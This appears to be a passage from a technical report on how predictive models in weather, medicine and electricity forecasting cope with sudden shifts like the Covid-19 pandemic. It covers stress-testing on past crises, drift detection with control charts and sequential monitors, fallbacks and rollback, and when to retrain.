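| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensembles, 2022 | ERA5 | AI |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensembles, 2022 | ECMWF analysis | Mixed |

The comparison with weather stations probably deserves the most weight, because neither AI model trained directly on station data. On that comparison, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record-breaking weather was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead.

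In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a tropical cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But the model tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 journal papers and concluded that physics-based models generally still forecast record-breaking weather better than data-driven models do. But only a handful of the papers dealt with record-breaking weather, and nearly all of those tested models that produce a single forecast. Newer evidence has weakened the conclusion for heat, though it still looks right for the strongest winds.

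### Keeping a past crisis out of training

In April 2024, a storm brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai's airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a square 100 km across was 60 mm in 12 hours. The training data for GraphCast, an AI model, could have included at most 33 mm there. GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead, so its forecasts had no hard cap at the local record. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

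Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The rain was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained many storms of the same type in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They did not prove that GraphCast had learned from those storms, because that would have required an expensive retraining without them.

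Some of the same researchers had done such an experiment with a smaller model, FourCastNet. They removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from its training data and then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest. It could not forecast them. When they removed these cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model had some success with Category 5 storms in that ocean, presumably because it had learned from storms in the other.

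Leaving a past crisis out of the training data and then testing the model on it is the most informative way to use that crisis, but what the test measures depends on what the team removes. A bank could train a credit model on data that exclude the 2008 financial crisis in one country, then test it on that country. If the training data still include the crisis in other countries, the test shows whether what the model learned there applies in this one. To test the model on a kind of crisis that is absent from its training data, the bank would have to remove 2008 for every country. It would also have to avoid adjusting the model until it passes, because those adjustments would fit the model to the crisis it is being tested on.

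The task also matters, because generating a plausible extreme event on request is easier than warning that one is coming. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model that produces artificial storms for estimating flood risk. Its developers kept the 96 most extreme storm periods out of training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still generated storms in the excluded range. But the developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and told it to generate an extreme storm.

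### Altering data to imitate a shock

If the records contain no suitable crisis, a team can simulate one by altering existing data, as NIST did with its digitally added masks. This works best when the alteration leaves the correct answers unchanged.

A hospital could imitate part of a lockdown in a similar way. In Munich, randomly removing about a quarter of the non-emergency patients from older records would reproduce the first wave's rise in the share of emergencies. The hospital could then check whether its model was still accurate on the new mix and how many alerts the staff would have to answer. Because the remaining patients would keep their old outcomes, the test would imitate a covariate shift but miss any concept drift, such as a new disease that made the same blood values more dangerous. The hospital could also raise the death rate for some groups in the test records, but it would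 have to guess which groups and by how much.

In weather forecasting, physics-based models can simulate some conditions that are missing from the records. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, a 2024 study of the storm behind the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam, used such a model to simulate the storm in a warmer climate and compared the AI models' results with the simulation. Two of the AI models lost almost all of the effect of the warming within 24 hours. The AI models tested are now old, but the method still works for new ones. Its weakness is that it treats the simulation as correct, so an AI model that disagreed with it for a good reason would also fail.

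Small changes to a real event can also produce an unprecedented one. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners can use such a storm to test their systems. It is possible according to the weather model that produced it, but the simulation doesn't estimate how likely it is.

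### Training methods meant to withstand change

Retraining may not fix a model that fails these tests. Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three simple changes to their pre-pandemic training data: giving older records less weight, using only the last six months, and putting all numerical inputs on a common scale. None prevented the drop in performance during the first wave. A few individual models held up better, but most of those had done poorly before the pandemic, so nobody would have chosen them.

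The test of the first method may not have been fair. As Kagerbauer and colleagues describe it, they multiplied the input values by a factor that rose from nearly 0 in 2014 to 1 at the end of 2019. An 80-year-old patient from 2014 would then have an age near 0 in the training data. The usual method leaves the values unchanged and gives older cases less weight in training. It would probably not have helped much either, since even the most recent records came from before the pandemic.

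Guo and colleagues tested more elaborate methods on intensive-care patients. Some are designed to find patterns that hold in every period of the training data, on the theory that they will also hold in the next. Another concentrates training on the period in which the model does worst. A second group of methods also uses records of new patients whose outcomes are still unknown, and adjusts the model so that it represents old and new patients similarly. The researchers trained all the models on data from 2008 to 2016, then used them to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator from 2017 to 2019.

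Overall, the special methods did no better than ordinary training on the same years, with some slightly better and others slightly worse. Newer data made more difference. Ordinary models trained on 2017–2019 had an AUROC up to 0.07 higher than those trained on 2008–2016. The changes in this hospital were gradual, so the special methods might still help in a sudden crisis. But a method that finds which patterns stayed constant in the past can't predict which of them a new event will change.

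### Language models and events after training

Test questions for chatbots should also be split by date. A language model's training data end at a cutoff date, and questions about earlier events mostly test what the model learned in training. To find out how a chatbot would handle the first weeks of a new pandemic, a team should write questions about events after the cutoff and ask each one twice, first with web search off and then with it on.

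With search off, the model has no access to the answer, so the test is whether its response acknowledges this or gives outdated information with confidence. Evaluators should score these outcomes separately, because a wrong answer about which hospital is open does more harm than no answer. With search on, the model may fail to search, find an outdated page, or find the right page and still answer from its training data. Saving the search results lets evaluators tell these failures apart. The questions also become less useful over time, because the next version's training data may include both the events and the answers.

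## Detecting a change and falling back

Tests before release can only cover events that have happened before or that someone has imagined. Once a model is in use, the people responsible for it also need to notice when conditions change and have a fallback while they work out what has happened.

### What to watch and how soon it arrives

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
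| Inputs, such as ages and blood values | At once | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Outputs, such as risk scores and alerts | At once | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Users' complaints | Days to weeks | Cases the model should have flagged but did not |
| True outcomes | Hours to years | Little, once enough of them are in |

Inputs and outputs are cheap to collect, but a frozen model computes its outputs from the inputs alone, so neither will reveal concept drift.

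Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as the nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts did in Michigan. But they are a poor guide to missed cases, because people complain about what they notice, and nurses are less likely to notice a patient the model fails to flag than a false alert that interrupts their work.

True outcomes are the best evidence that a model's accuracy has changed, but they are often the slowest to arrive. A weather forecaster can check a prediction of tomorrow's temperature within a day or so. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues used, the outcomes included death within 90 days for Covid-19 patients, death within 180 days for people waiting for a liver transplant, and survival five years after a cancer diagnosis. A hospital that started using the cancer model today would wait five years for its first complete results.

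Early outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a model predicts death within 28 days, and five of 100 new patients die in the first week. Nobody can yet count the other 95 as survivors, so every known outcome is a death. A team can avoid this error by comparing the new patients' seven-day death rate with that of earlier patients.

Some outcomes, such as diagnoses from X-rays, are known only if someone pays an expert to determine them. Software can extract diagnoses from written reports more cheaply, but Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, warn that the same shift that affects a model's predictions can also make these automatic labels wrong.

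### Comparing new cases with old ones

A two-sample test estimates how easily chance could explain the difference between two groups of cases. It needs no outcomes, so a team can run it on inputs or outputs as soon as enough cases have come in. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used a common version on chest X-rays:

1. Take 200 older cases and 200 recent ones, each described by a list of numbers.
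2. Transform the numbers so that differences in spread and shape count as well as differences in level, then measure the distance between the two groups' averages.
3. Shuffle all 400 cases into two random groups of 200 and measure the distance again. Do this 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

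If four shuffles produced a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.005. Random grouping rarely produces a distance this large, so the recent cases probably come from a different mix.

The test is insensitive when the groups are small. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients in a set of 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. With 500 X-rays per group, the test missed every increase they tried, but with 4,000 it detected the change once the increase reached 40%. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

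Testing a longer period of data provides more cases, but it can mix a crisis with ordinary weeks. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicted deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift in the pandemic data as a whole, but when they tested a moving 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

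### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

Much of what changes in a model's data may have no effect on its outputs. The two X-ray classifiers that Badea and colleagues studied turn each image into 1,024 internal numbers and compute their diagnoses from weighted sums of those numbers. The researchers made six changes to the numbers, three per classifier, that cancelled out in every sum and left all the outputs the same to about 13 decimal places. A test on a summary of the internal numbers detected all six changes, while a test on the outputs detected none.

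They also altered the images, such as by blurring or rotating them. The test on the internal numbers detected 97% of these alterations, and the test on the outputs detected 52%. Neither classifier had reached the accuracy that the researchers required in advance, so these rates may not apply to a hospital's system. The average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the probabilities had worsened, but the internal numbers were the best guide to how much the ranking had worsened.

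Similarly, in Mississauga, a two-sample test on images and outputs detected the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay, but the classifier's AUROC stayed fairly stable throughout. Kore and colleagues recommend treating such an alarm as a reason to collect outcomes and re-evaluate the model. That seems right, since a team that responded to every alarm by retraining would often be retraining a model that still worked.

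The size of a change in hospital practice is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, and Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. After doctors at another hospital began ordering two other blood tests less often, the model's AUROC among patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

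Other shifts do harm without changing the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary sepsis model whose only input is the patient's age. A new microbe that was especially severe in children would be harmful even if patients' ages stayed the same. Methods that compare only inputs cannot detect this kind of change, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out. An influx of patients older than any in the training data would also be harmful, but it could be detected from their ages. An influx of young adults would be harmless, because the model learned from many of them and their risk is easy to predict.

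WATCH therefore combines two monitors. One tracks the inputs, and the other tracks how unusual each outcome is given the model's prediction. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If the inputs shift mildly, WATCH gives more weight to older cases that resemble the new ones, which prevents many needless alarms. But the second monitor needs true outcomes, so it can't detect a change until they arrive.

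### A control chart for the sepsis alerts

A control chart, which is a simpler tool, would have helped with the Michigan sepsis alerts. It plots one number over time, with limits calculated from a normal period, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) from the average. If the weekly figures follow a bell curve and nothing changes, a chart with both an upper and a lower limit gives a false alarm about once every 370 weeks.

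The weekly figures from Wong and colleagues start eight weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case. In those eight weeks, an average of 9.0% of patients had an alert on a given day, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 9.0 + 3 × 0.43, or about 10.3%.

A three-sigma chart considers each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive weeks. If z is the number of standard deviations by which this week's figure exceeds the average, the running total is

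new total = old total + z − k, or zero if that is negative

and the chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes the calculation in this form. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, which give a false alarm about once in 465 weeks, according to a statistics textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches 5 in roughly ten weeks. A three-sigma chart would take about 44.

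Applied to the sepsis figures, with the CUSUM starting from zero in the week of the first case, the charts give these results:

| Week beginning | Patients with an alert | Standard deviations above average | CUSUM total | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of first case | 9.4% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 921 |
| 7 days after | 10.6% | 3.6 | 3.4 | 911 |
| 14 days after | 15.2% | 14.3 | 17.2 | 1,042 |
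| 21 days after | 20.5% | 26.7 | 43.5 | 1,363 |
| Upper limit | 10.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1,047 |

The share of patients with an alert crosses its limit in the week beginning on day 7. The raw count looks normal that week, at 911 alerts a day against a pre-pandemic average of 921, because the hospitals had fewer patients. The count is still just under its own three-sigma limit a week later, so a team that charted only the count would have had its first signal two weeks later than one that charted the share. The CUSUM chart signals one week after the three-sigma chart because this rise was large and sudden rather than small and lasting. Running both charts takes almost no effort.

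A signal at the end of that week would have come one to two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. However, nobody could have drawn this chart at the time, because it pools hospitals whose first cases came on different dates. The change in the share of patients with alerts also varied more among smaller hospitals than larger ones. A single small hospital would have more random variation from week to week, so it would need a wider limit.

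The eight-week baseline is also short, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88 points. At the upper end, the limit would be 11.7%, and the signal would come a week later. Data from a single winter also can't show how alerts vary with the seasons. A hospital with several years of scores should use them for the baseline.

### Tracking the error itself

Once outcomes arrive, a team can track the model's error directly. Suppose it tests every week whether the error has risen, treating a p-value below 0.05 as an alarm. Even if nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. The team could demand much stronger evidence each week, but then it would take longer to detect real problems.

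Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a method that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the team looks. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

U is a cautiously high estimate of the model's error before release, and the tolerance is the increase in error the team will accept. L is a cautiously low estimate of the average error since release, which the method updates as outcomes arrive. The method calculates L so that, with high probability, it never exceeds the true average during monitoring. If the team allows a 5% chance in total that U or L is wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life is at most 5%.

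In one of their simulations, with 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With the same margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a model with a measured error of 10% would trigger an alarm once L passed 17.5%. The guarantee holds for any shift, but it assumes cases are independent, and patients infected in the same outbreak may not be.

Because the method tracks error, it does not flag harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on images they had distorted. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise the error by more than the 10 points they tolerated. Moving the digits off-center did, although it looks like the mildest of the three changes to a person.

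The method's main weakness in a crisis is that it averages over the whole time since release. Suppose a model has a 10% error for a year, the team tolerates 15%, and the error then jumps to 30%. With the same number of cases each month, the average takes four months to reach 15%, and L takes longer. One remedy is to start a new test every day and respond to the first one that signals. The guarantee then applies to the time until the first false alarm, which averages at least 100 days if each test has a 1% chance of ever giving one.

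Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error instead of the average, by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the error exceeds an acceptable level. After each case, the method updates the money:

new money = old money × (1 + stake × (loss − acceptable error))

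The loss is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. With an acceptable error of 10% and a stake of 2, each mistake multiplies the money by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error is 10%, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A team that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can therefore use 20 as its limit. If the error is 30% from the start, the money typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases. But a long run of good performance shrinks the money, so the stake should vary with the model's recent record, as the method allows.

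Larger problems are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in error grows.

When true outcomes are hard to obtain, an automatic grader can supply some of them. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true answers with many from another model, and use the true ones to correct that model's bias. They tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true answer for every 15 ungraded questions. From step 200, they gave it questions that were too hard for it, and its average error passed the acceptable level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used the true answers alone,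 so the automatic grader removed only a small part of the delay.

These guarantees all limit false alarms, but none ensures that a monitor will detect a harmful change by a given date. Waiting for outcomes delays detection further. For a model that predicts death within 28 days, a monitor of this kind would have little outcome data in the first month of a pandemic.

### The first response

The team therefore usually has to respond before it knows the cause. It can keep the model running and check more cases by hand, or use the model only for tasks it can still do, such as ranking patients when its probabilities are no longer reliable.

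The model can also abstain on unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes a competition among programs that diagnose skin conditions from images. The best program's accuracy, averaged across diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected clinical variety. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially difficult. According to the review, passing such images to a person can be safer than giving a confident answer.

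Abstention has two weaknesses in a crisis. A rule that flags unfamiliar inputs won't help if familiar inputs have acquired a new meaning. Abstention also creates the most work when staff are busiest. If a model handles 1,000 cases a day and an epidemic raises its abstention rate from 5% to 40%, people have to decide 400 cases a day instead of 50.

In a system designed for graceful degradation, a failure reduces service in steps instead of ending it at once. A hospital that forecasts its bed needs could start with the full model, then switch to last week's average admissions, and finally ask each ward for an estimate. Each fallback is cruder than the method before it but relies on less. Staff have to rehearse the last steps, because people who have depended on a model for years may have lost some of their skill at working without it.

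### Backups that fail together

A fallback is useful only if it still works when the main model does not. If a model and its backup are each wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause makes both systems fail. If half of each one's errors arise this way, both are wrong on just over 2.5% of cases, about ten times as many.

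Shared training data can cause a model and its backup to fail together. In Linz, all six machine learning methods for diagnosing Covid-19 lost accuracy on later patients, so a hospital that used one of them as a backup for another would have gained little. The same is true of AI weather models trained on the same records.

A fallback can share a model's weakness even if it wasn't trained on data. Wong and colleagues note that before hospitals had machine learning models for sepsis, they used simple rules such as the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, which include fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing. Many Covid-19 patients also have these signs. A hospital that replaced its sepsis model with this rule in April 2020 would probably still have had too many alerts.

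An independent fallback also needs to be accurate. The best single blood value in Linz kept its accuracy on the later patients but was still much less accurate than the weakened model. For Google Flu Trends, the CDC's slightly older figures would have been a better fallback. A team can look for such a fallback in advance by running each candidate on past crises and counting the cases that both it and the model got wrong.

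### What rollback can undo

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works when an update caused the problem. If the new version of a model learned from faulty records, the old version doesn't have the errors that came from them.

Rollback can't restore the conditions that an earlier version was trained on. The Michigan hospital had no better version to return to in April 2020, because its patients had changed. Rollback can even make predictions worse. Restoring Google's original flu model after a doubtful estimate in autumn 2009 would have roughly tripled the typical error, because the replacement had been trained on data from the pandemic's first months.

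A bad update can also happen just as the world changes, especially if a crisis rushed the team into updating. Rolling back then undoes only the damage the update caused. The team should compare both versions on the newest cases before switching, and if neither is good enough, it needs a different kind of fallback.

### The cost of switching off and who decides

Switching off a weakened model can do more harm than leaving it on. The decision should depend on how well people would do without the model, not on how well it used to work. In the earlier example, a test for an illness that affects 2% of 1,000 people produces 114 alerts, of which 16 are right. If staff would have recognized 12 of those 16 patients anyway, switching off the test spares them 114 alerts, but they miss four patients. With the test on, they answer nearly 30 alerts for each additional patient found. For a deadly illness,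 that might be worthwhile on a normal day, but not on a ward with no nurses to spare.

Pausing the sepsis model in Michigan probably did little harm. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of almost 40,000 hospitalizations there in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that the staff had not. The Munich surgical model, by contrast, still ranked patients well in the first wave, so a hospital that relied on it would have needed a very good alternative to justify switching it off.

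Defaults that look cautious can also do harm. Timans and colleagues give two examples: a factory that stops its production line after an alarm, and a lender that refuses all loans. If the alarm was false, the factory loses output and the lender turns away people who would have repaid.

DHInsights reports that a committee responsible for clinical AI decided to switch off the model in Michigan. In a supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues recommend such a committee, with members who understand both the system and its clinical use. A committee can weigh missed cases against workload better than a developer who never sees the ward. But it may take days to meet, and Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly.

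A sensible arrangement is to let a named person on duty pause the model immediately, and to have the committee review the decision soon afterwards. The committee should agree in advance which signals justify a pause, what replaces the model, and what evidence would justify using it again. To collect that evidence, the hospital can keep calculating the model's scores without showing them to staff, and compare the scores with patients' outcomes as those become known.

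## Deciding whether and how fast to retrain

Pausing a model or switching to a fallback gives the team time to decide what to do about the model itself. The team can leave it unchanged and wait for earlier conditions to return, correct a few of its numbers, or retrain it fully on data that include the new conditions.

These options need very different amounts of new data. In April and May 2020, the Munich hospital operated on 2,251 patients, of whom 22 died. Those figures are consistent with a true death rate between 0.6% and 1.5%. The rate before the pandemic was 0.8%, so the hospital could not have known whether to raise all its risk estimates slightly, and it had far too few deaths to relearn how hundreds of inputs relate to the risk of dying. The New York model for Covid-19 patients was a better candidate for a small correction, because its main fault was that its estimates were too high.

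The team must also choose how quickly the model should react. A model that weights last week's data heavily adapts within days, but it also follows random ups and downs, and it may still be adapted to the crisis when the crisis ends. In 2020, fast but limited corrections greatly improved forecasts of French electricity demand, while the retrained surgical models in Munich did worse than the old ones.

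### Electricity demand in France

Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so suppliers plan production around forecasts of demand. France's main supplier, EDF, uses a generalized additive model, which adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs. Its forecasts are usually off by about 1%. In the first weeks of the March 2020 lockdown, they were off by about 5%, mostly because they overestimated demand, and experts had to correct them by hand.

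Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested several ways to correct such a model in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020). They trained the model on French electricity demand from January 2012 to August 2019, with a separate version for each half-hour of the day. The inputs included temperature, the day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier.

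Most of their corrections kept the shape of every curve and changed only how much each one counted, by multiplying it by an adjustable factor. This left only ten numbers to estimate for each half-hour. The simplest way to estimate them is exponential forgetting, which chooses the factors that minimize

sum over past days of e^(−age/m) × (actual demand − predicted demand)²

Here m is the memory in days. An observation m days old counts about 37% as much as a new one. The researchers chose the value of m that had worked best in the last year of the training data. That year had no lockdown, so the memory was probably too long for a lockdown.

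A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time, also keeps an estimate of how uncertain the factors are. After each day it makes this update:

new factors = old factors + K × (actual demand − predicted demand)

K = P f / (fᵀ P f + σ²)

new P = P − K fᵀ P + Q

In these formulas, f lists the values of the curves that day, P is the uncertainty about the factors, and σ² is the variance of the random part of demand. Q is the uncertainty added each day because the factors may have changed. K, the gain, sets how strongly the filter reacts to a forecast error.

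With a single factor and f equal to 1, the gain is P / (P + σ²). If P is 1% of σ², the gain is about 0.01, and a forecast that is 20 points too high lowers the next one by 0.2 points. If P equals σ², the gain is 0.5, and the same error lowers the next forecast by 10 points.

A filter that has followed stable demand for years has a small uncertainty P and reacts slowly. Obst and colleagues therefore made Q very large for one day at the start of the lockdown, which raised P to about its initial level. In the single-factor example, with Q at zero afterwards, the gain would be about 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. After four days the filter would have removed about 16 of the 20 points of error, compared with less than one point without the change to Q.

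They also tried fine-tuning, which can change every coefficient in the model. It starts from the old values and takes 50 to 100 small steps toward values that fit the new data better. Only the coefficients for recent demand changed noticeably. The original model had learned that demand jumps from Sunday to Monday, but in lockdown every day looked much like a Saturday, so the coefficient for Monday fell and the one for Saturday rose.

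None of these methods can help on the first day of a lockdown, when there are no new data. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data up to the eve of the French lockdown, and measured how much its coefficients had changed. They scaled those changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added them to the French model's coefficients.

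The table shows the average percentage error of each method. The researchers counted the lockdown from March 16, a day before it officially began, because behavior had already changed.

| Method | Sept 2019 to mid-March 2020 | Mid-March to mid-April | Mid-April to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, Q always zero | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
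| Same, with large Q at lockdown | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, small daily Q | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same, with large Q at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italy only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Correction from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

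Telling the filter that a break had occurred made the largest difference. With Q always zero, the filter in effect refits the ten factors every day on the whole history, weighting all days equally. That barely helped in the first month, because a few weeks of lockdown had little weight against years of normal demand. A team that simply adds the newest data to a long history and retrains may have the same problem.

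The Italian correction helped at first. On the first two days, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for the best Kalman filter. But from mid-April it was much worse than no correction. Obst and colleagues attribute this to Italian demand recovering faster than French demand.

The last row of the table shows a combination of the forecasts that gives more weight to those that have recently done well. One of the forecasts treated every day as a Saturday. It was poor on its own, but it was too low when the others were too high, so including it cut the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

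Even the combination had about twice its usual error in that month. The study was also done after the event, and it used actual temperatures where a supplier would have had only forecasts. An open competition to forecast demand after the start of the pandemic provides better evidence that such methods work. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe winning it with a related approach. They changed their method by trial and error during the competition and report results only for the final version, so those results probably overstate its accuracy somewhat. That version included an algorithm that adapts the filter's variances to the data, which should reduce the need to enter the date of a break by hand.

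Researchers used Kalman filters again to forecast French electricity demand during the 2022 energy crisis. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) notes that the filter changes the relative importance of each curve but preserves its shape. It could adapt to households using less heating at every temperature, but less well to households waiting for colder weather before turning it on.

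Electricity demand is also an unusually easy case, because the true outcome is known within a day and governments announced the lockdowns. A hospital could use the same formulas, but it might have to wait weeks for the outcomes it needs to make its first correction.

### Predictions that reach past the crisis

A correction that improves a model's forecast for the next day can worsen its forecast for the next year. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts hourly electricity demand up to a year ahead in 24 European countries. The model estimated the current level of demand and held it constant over the forecast period. In spring 2020 it therefore carried the lockdown level forward for a year, although demand recovered quickly once restrictions ended.

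Removing this component is not a general solution. Averaged over 100 forecasts from the whole study period, removing it lowered the error for France from 3.76 to 3.53 gigawatts but raised the error for Germany from 2.32 to 2.40 gigawatts.

Zimmermann and Ziel then added an indicator for the weeks of lockdown, so that the model could estimate their effect separately from the lasting level. The error fell to 3.60 gigawatts in France and 2.29 in Germany. They used the actual lockdown dates, including some that nobody could have known when forecasting, so these figures show what is possible with perfect information about restrictions.

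Economists had a similar problem with models of how employment and spending respond to economic shocks. According to *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021), adding ten months of pandemic data completely changed the shape of one model's estimated responses. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) reports that a measure of economic activity was 13 standard deviations below its average even after the usual adjustment for outliers. When a model is fitted by minimizing squared errors, a month that extreme can affect the estimates as much as 169 months one standard deviation from the average. In the same paper, removing the variation linked to Covid-19 indicators before fitting the model gave estimated responses similar to those from before the pandemic.

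A few months of new data can barely change a refitted model or can dominate it, depending on how extreme the data are and how the method weights them. Labeling the crisis in the data partly avoids both problems, because the team can keep the records without treating them as normal. But the label helps in a future crisis only if that crisis has similar effects.

### Surgery deaths in Munich

The Munich surgical model combines many small decision trees. Andonov and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same pre-pandemic records, then retrained both models after adding records from the first wave (April and May 2020). They tested the original and retrained versions on later patients, as conditions were returning to normal.

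| AUROC on | Trees, frozen | Trees, retrained | Network, frozen | Network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back patients from each model's own period | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| June to September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.747 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
| June to October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.884 |

The retrained versions were worse in every period, especially in the summer after the first wave. Andonov and colleagues conclude that retraining can harm a model when a change is only temporary, and they warn against retraining too early.

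The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. For that summer, the 95% interval for the trees is 0.909 to 0.953 for the frozen version and 0.870 to 0.943 for the retrained one. For the network, it is 0.861 to 0.953 for the frozen version and 0.608 to 0.887 for the retrained one. Both pairs overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference but means the gaps could well be due to chance.

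The retrained and frozen trees may not have been tested on the same patients. Andonov and colleagues report that the retrained trees caught 46.2% of the deaths that summer, with an interval of 19.2% to 74.9%. Catching 6 deaths out of 13 would give exactly those figures, but 61 patients died in those months. The figures for the frozen trees fit 41 out of 61. If the retrained trees were scored on only about a fifth of the patients, part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups of patients.

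It is also hard to see how the first wave could have harmed the model so much. Its patients made up about 2% of the training data, and only about 13 of the 22 who died would have been in the part used to fit the model. They were somewhat older and sicker than usual, but nowhere near 13 standard deviations from the average.

Another possible cause is that retraining, which included a new search for the best settings, simply produced a worse model by chance. The first row of the table shows that the retrained versions also did worse on their own held-back patients. About 98% of those patients had surgery before the pandemic, so adapting to the first wave should have had little effect on those scores. The retrained trees used only 275 inputs, compared with 587 in the frozen version, which is a large change for 2% more data. The network still scored only 0.885 when the researchers trained it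 on the whole period up to October 2021.

Later work by the same group gives an idea of how much such models vary. Kagerbauer and colleagues trained 198 tree-based models and 22 neural networks on the same pre-pandemic records, with different randomly chosen settings. On patients from early 2020, the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.01 among the tree-based models and 0.02 among the networks. On first-wave patients, the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.04. Differences of this size could account for most of the trees' loss of 0.024 but not easily for the network's loss of 0.16, although the estimate for the network is very uncertain.

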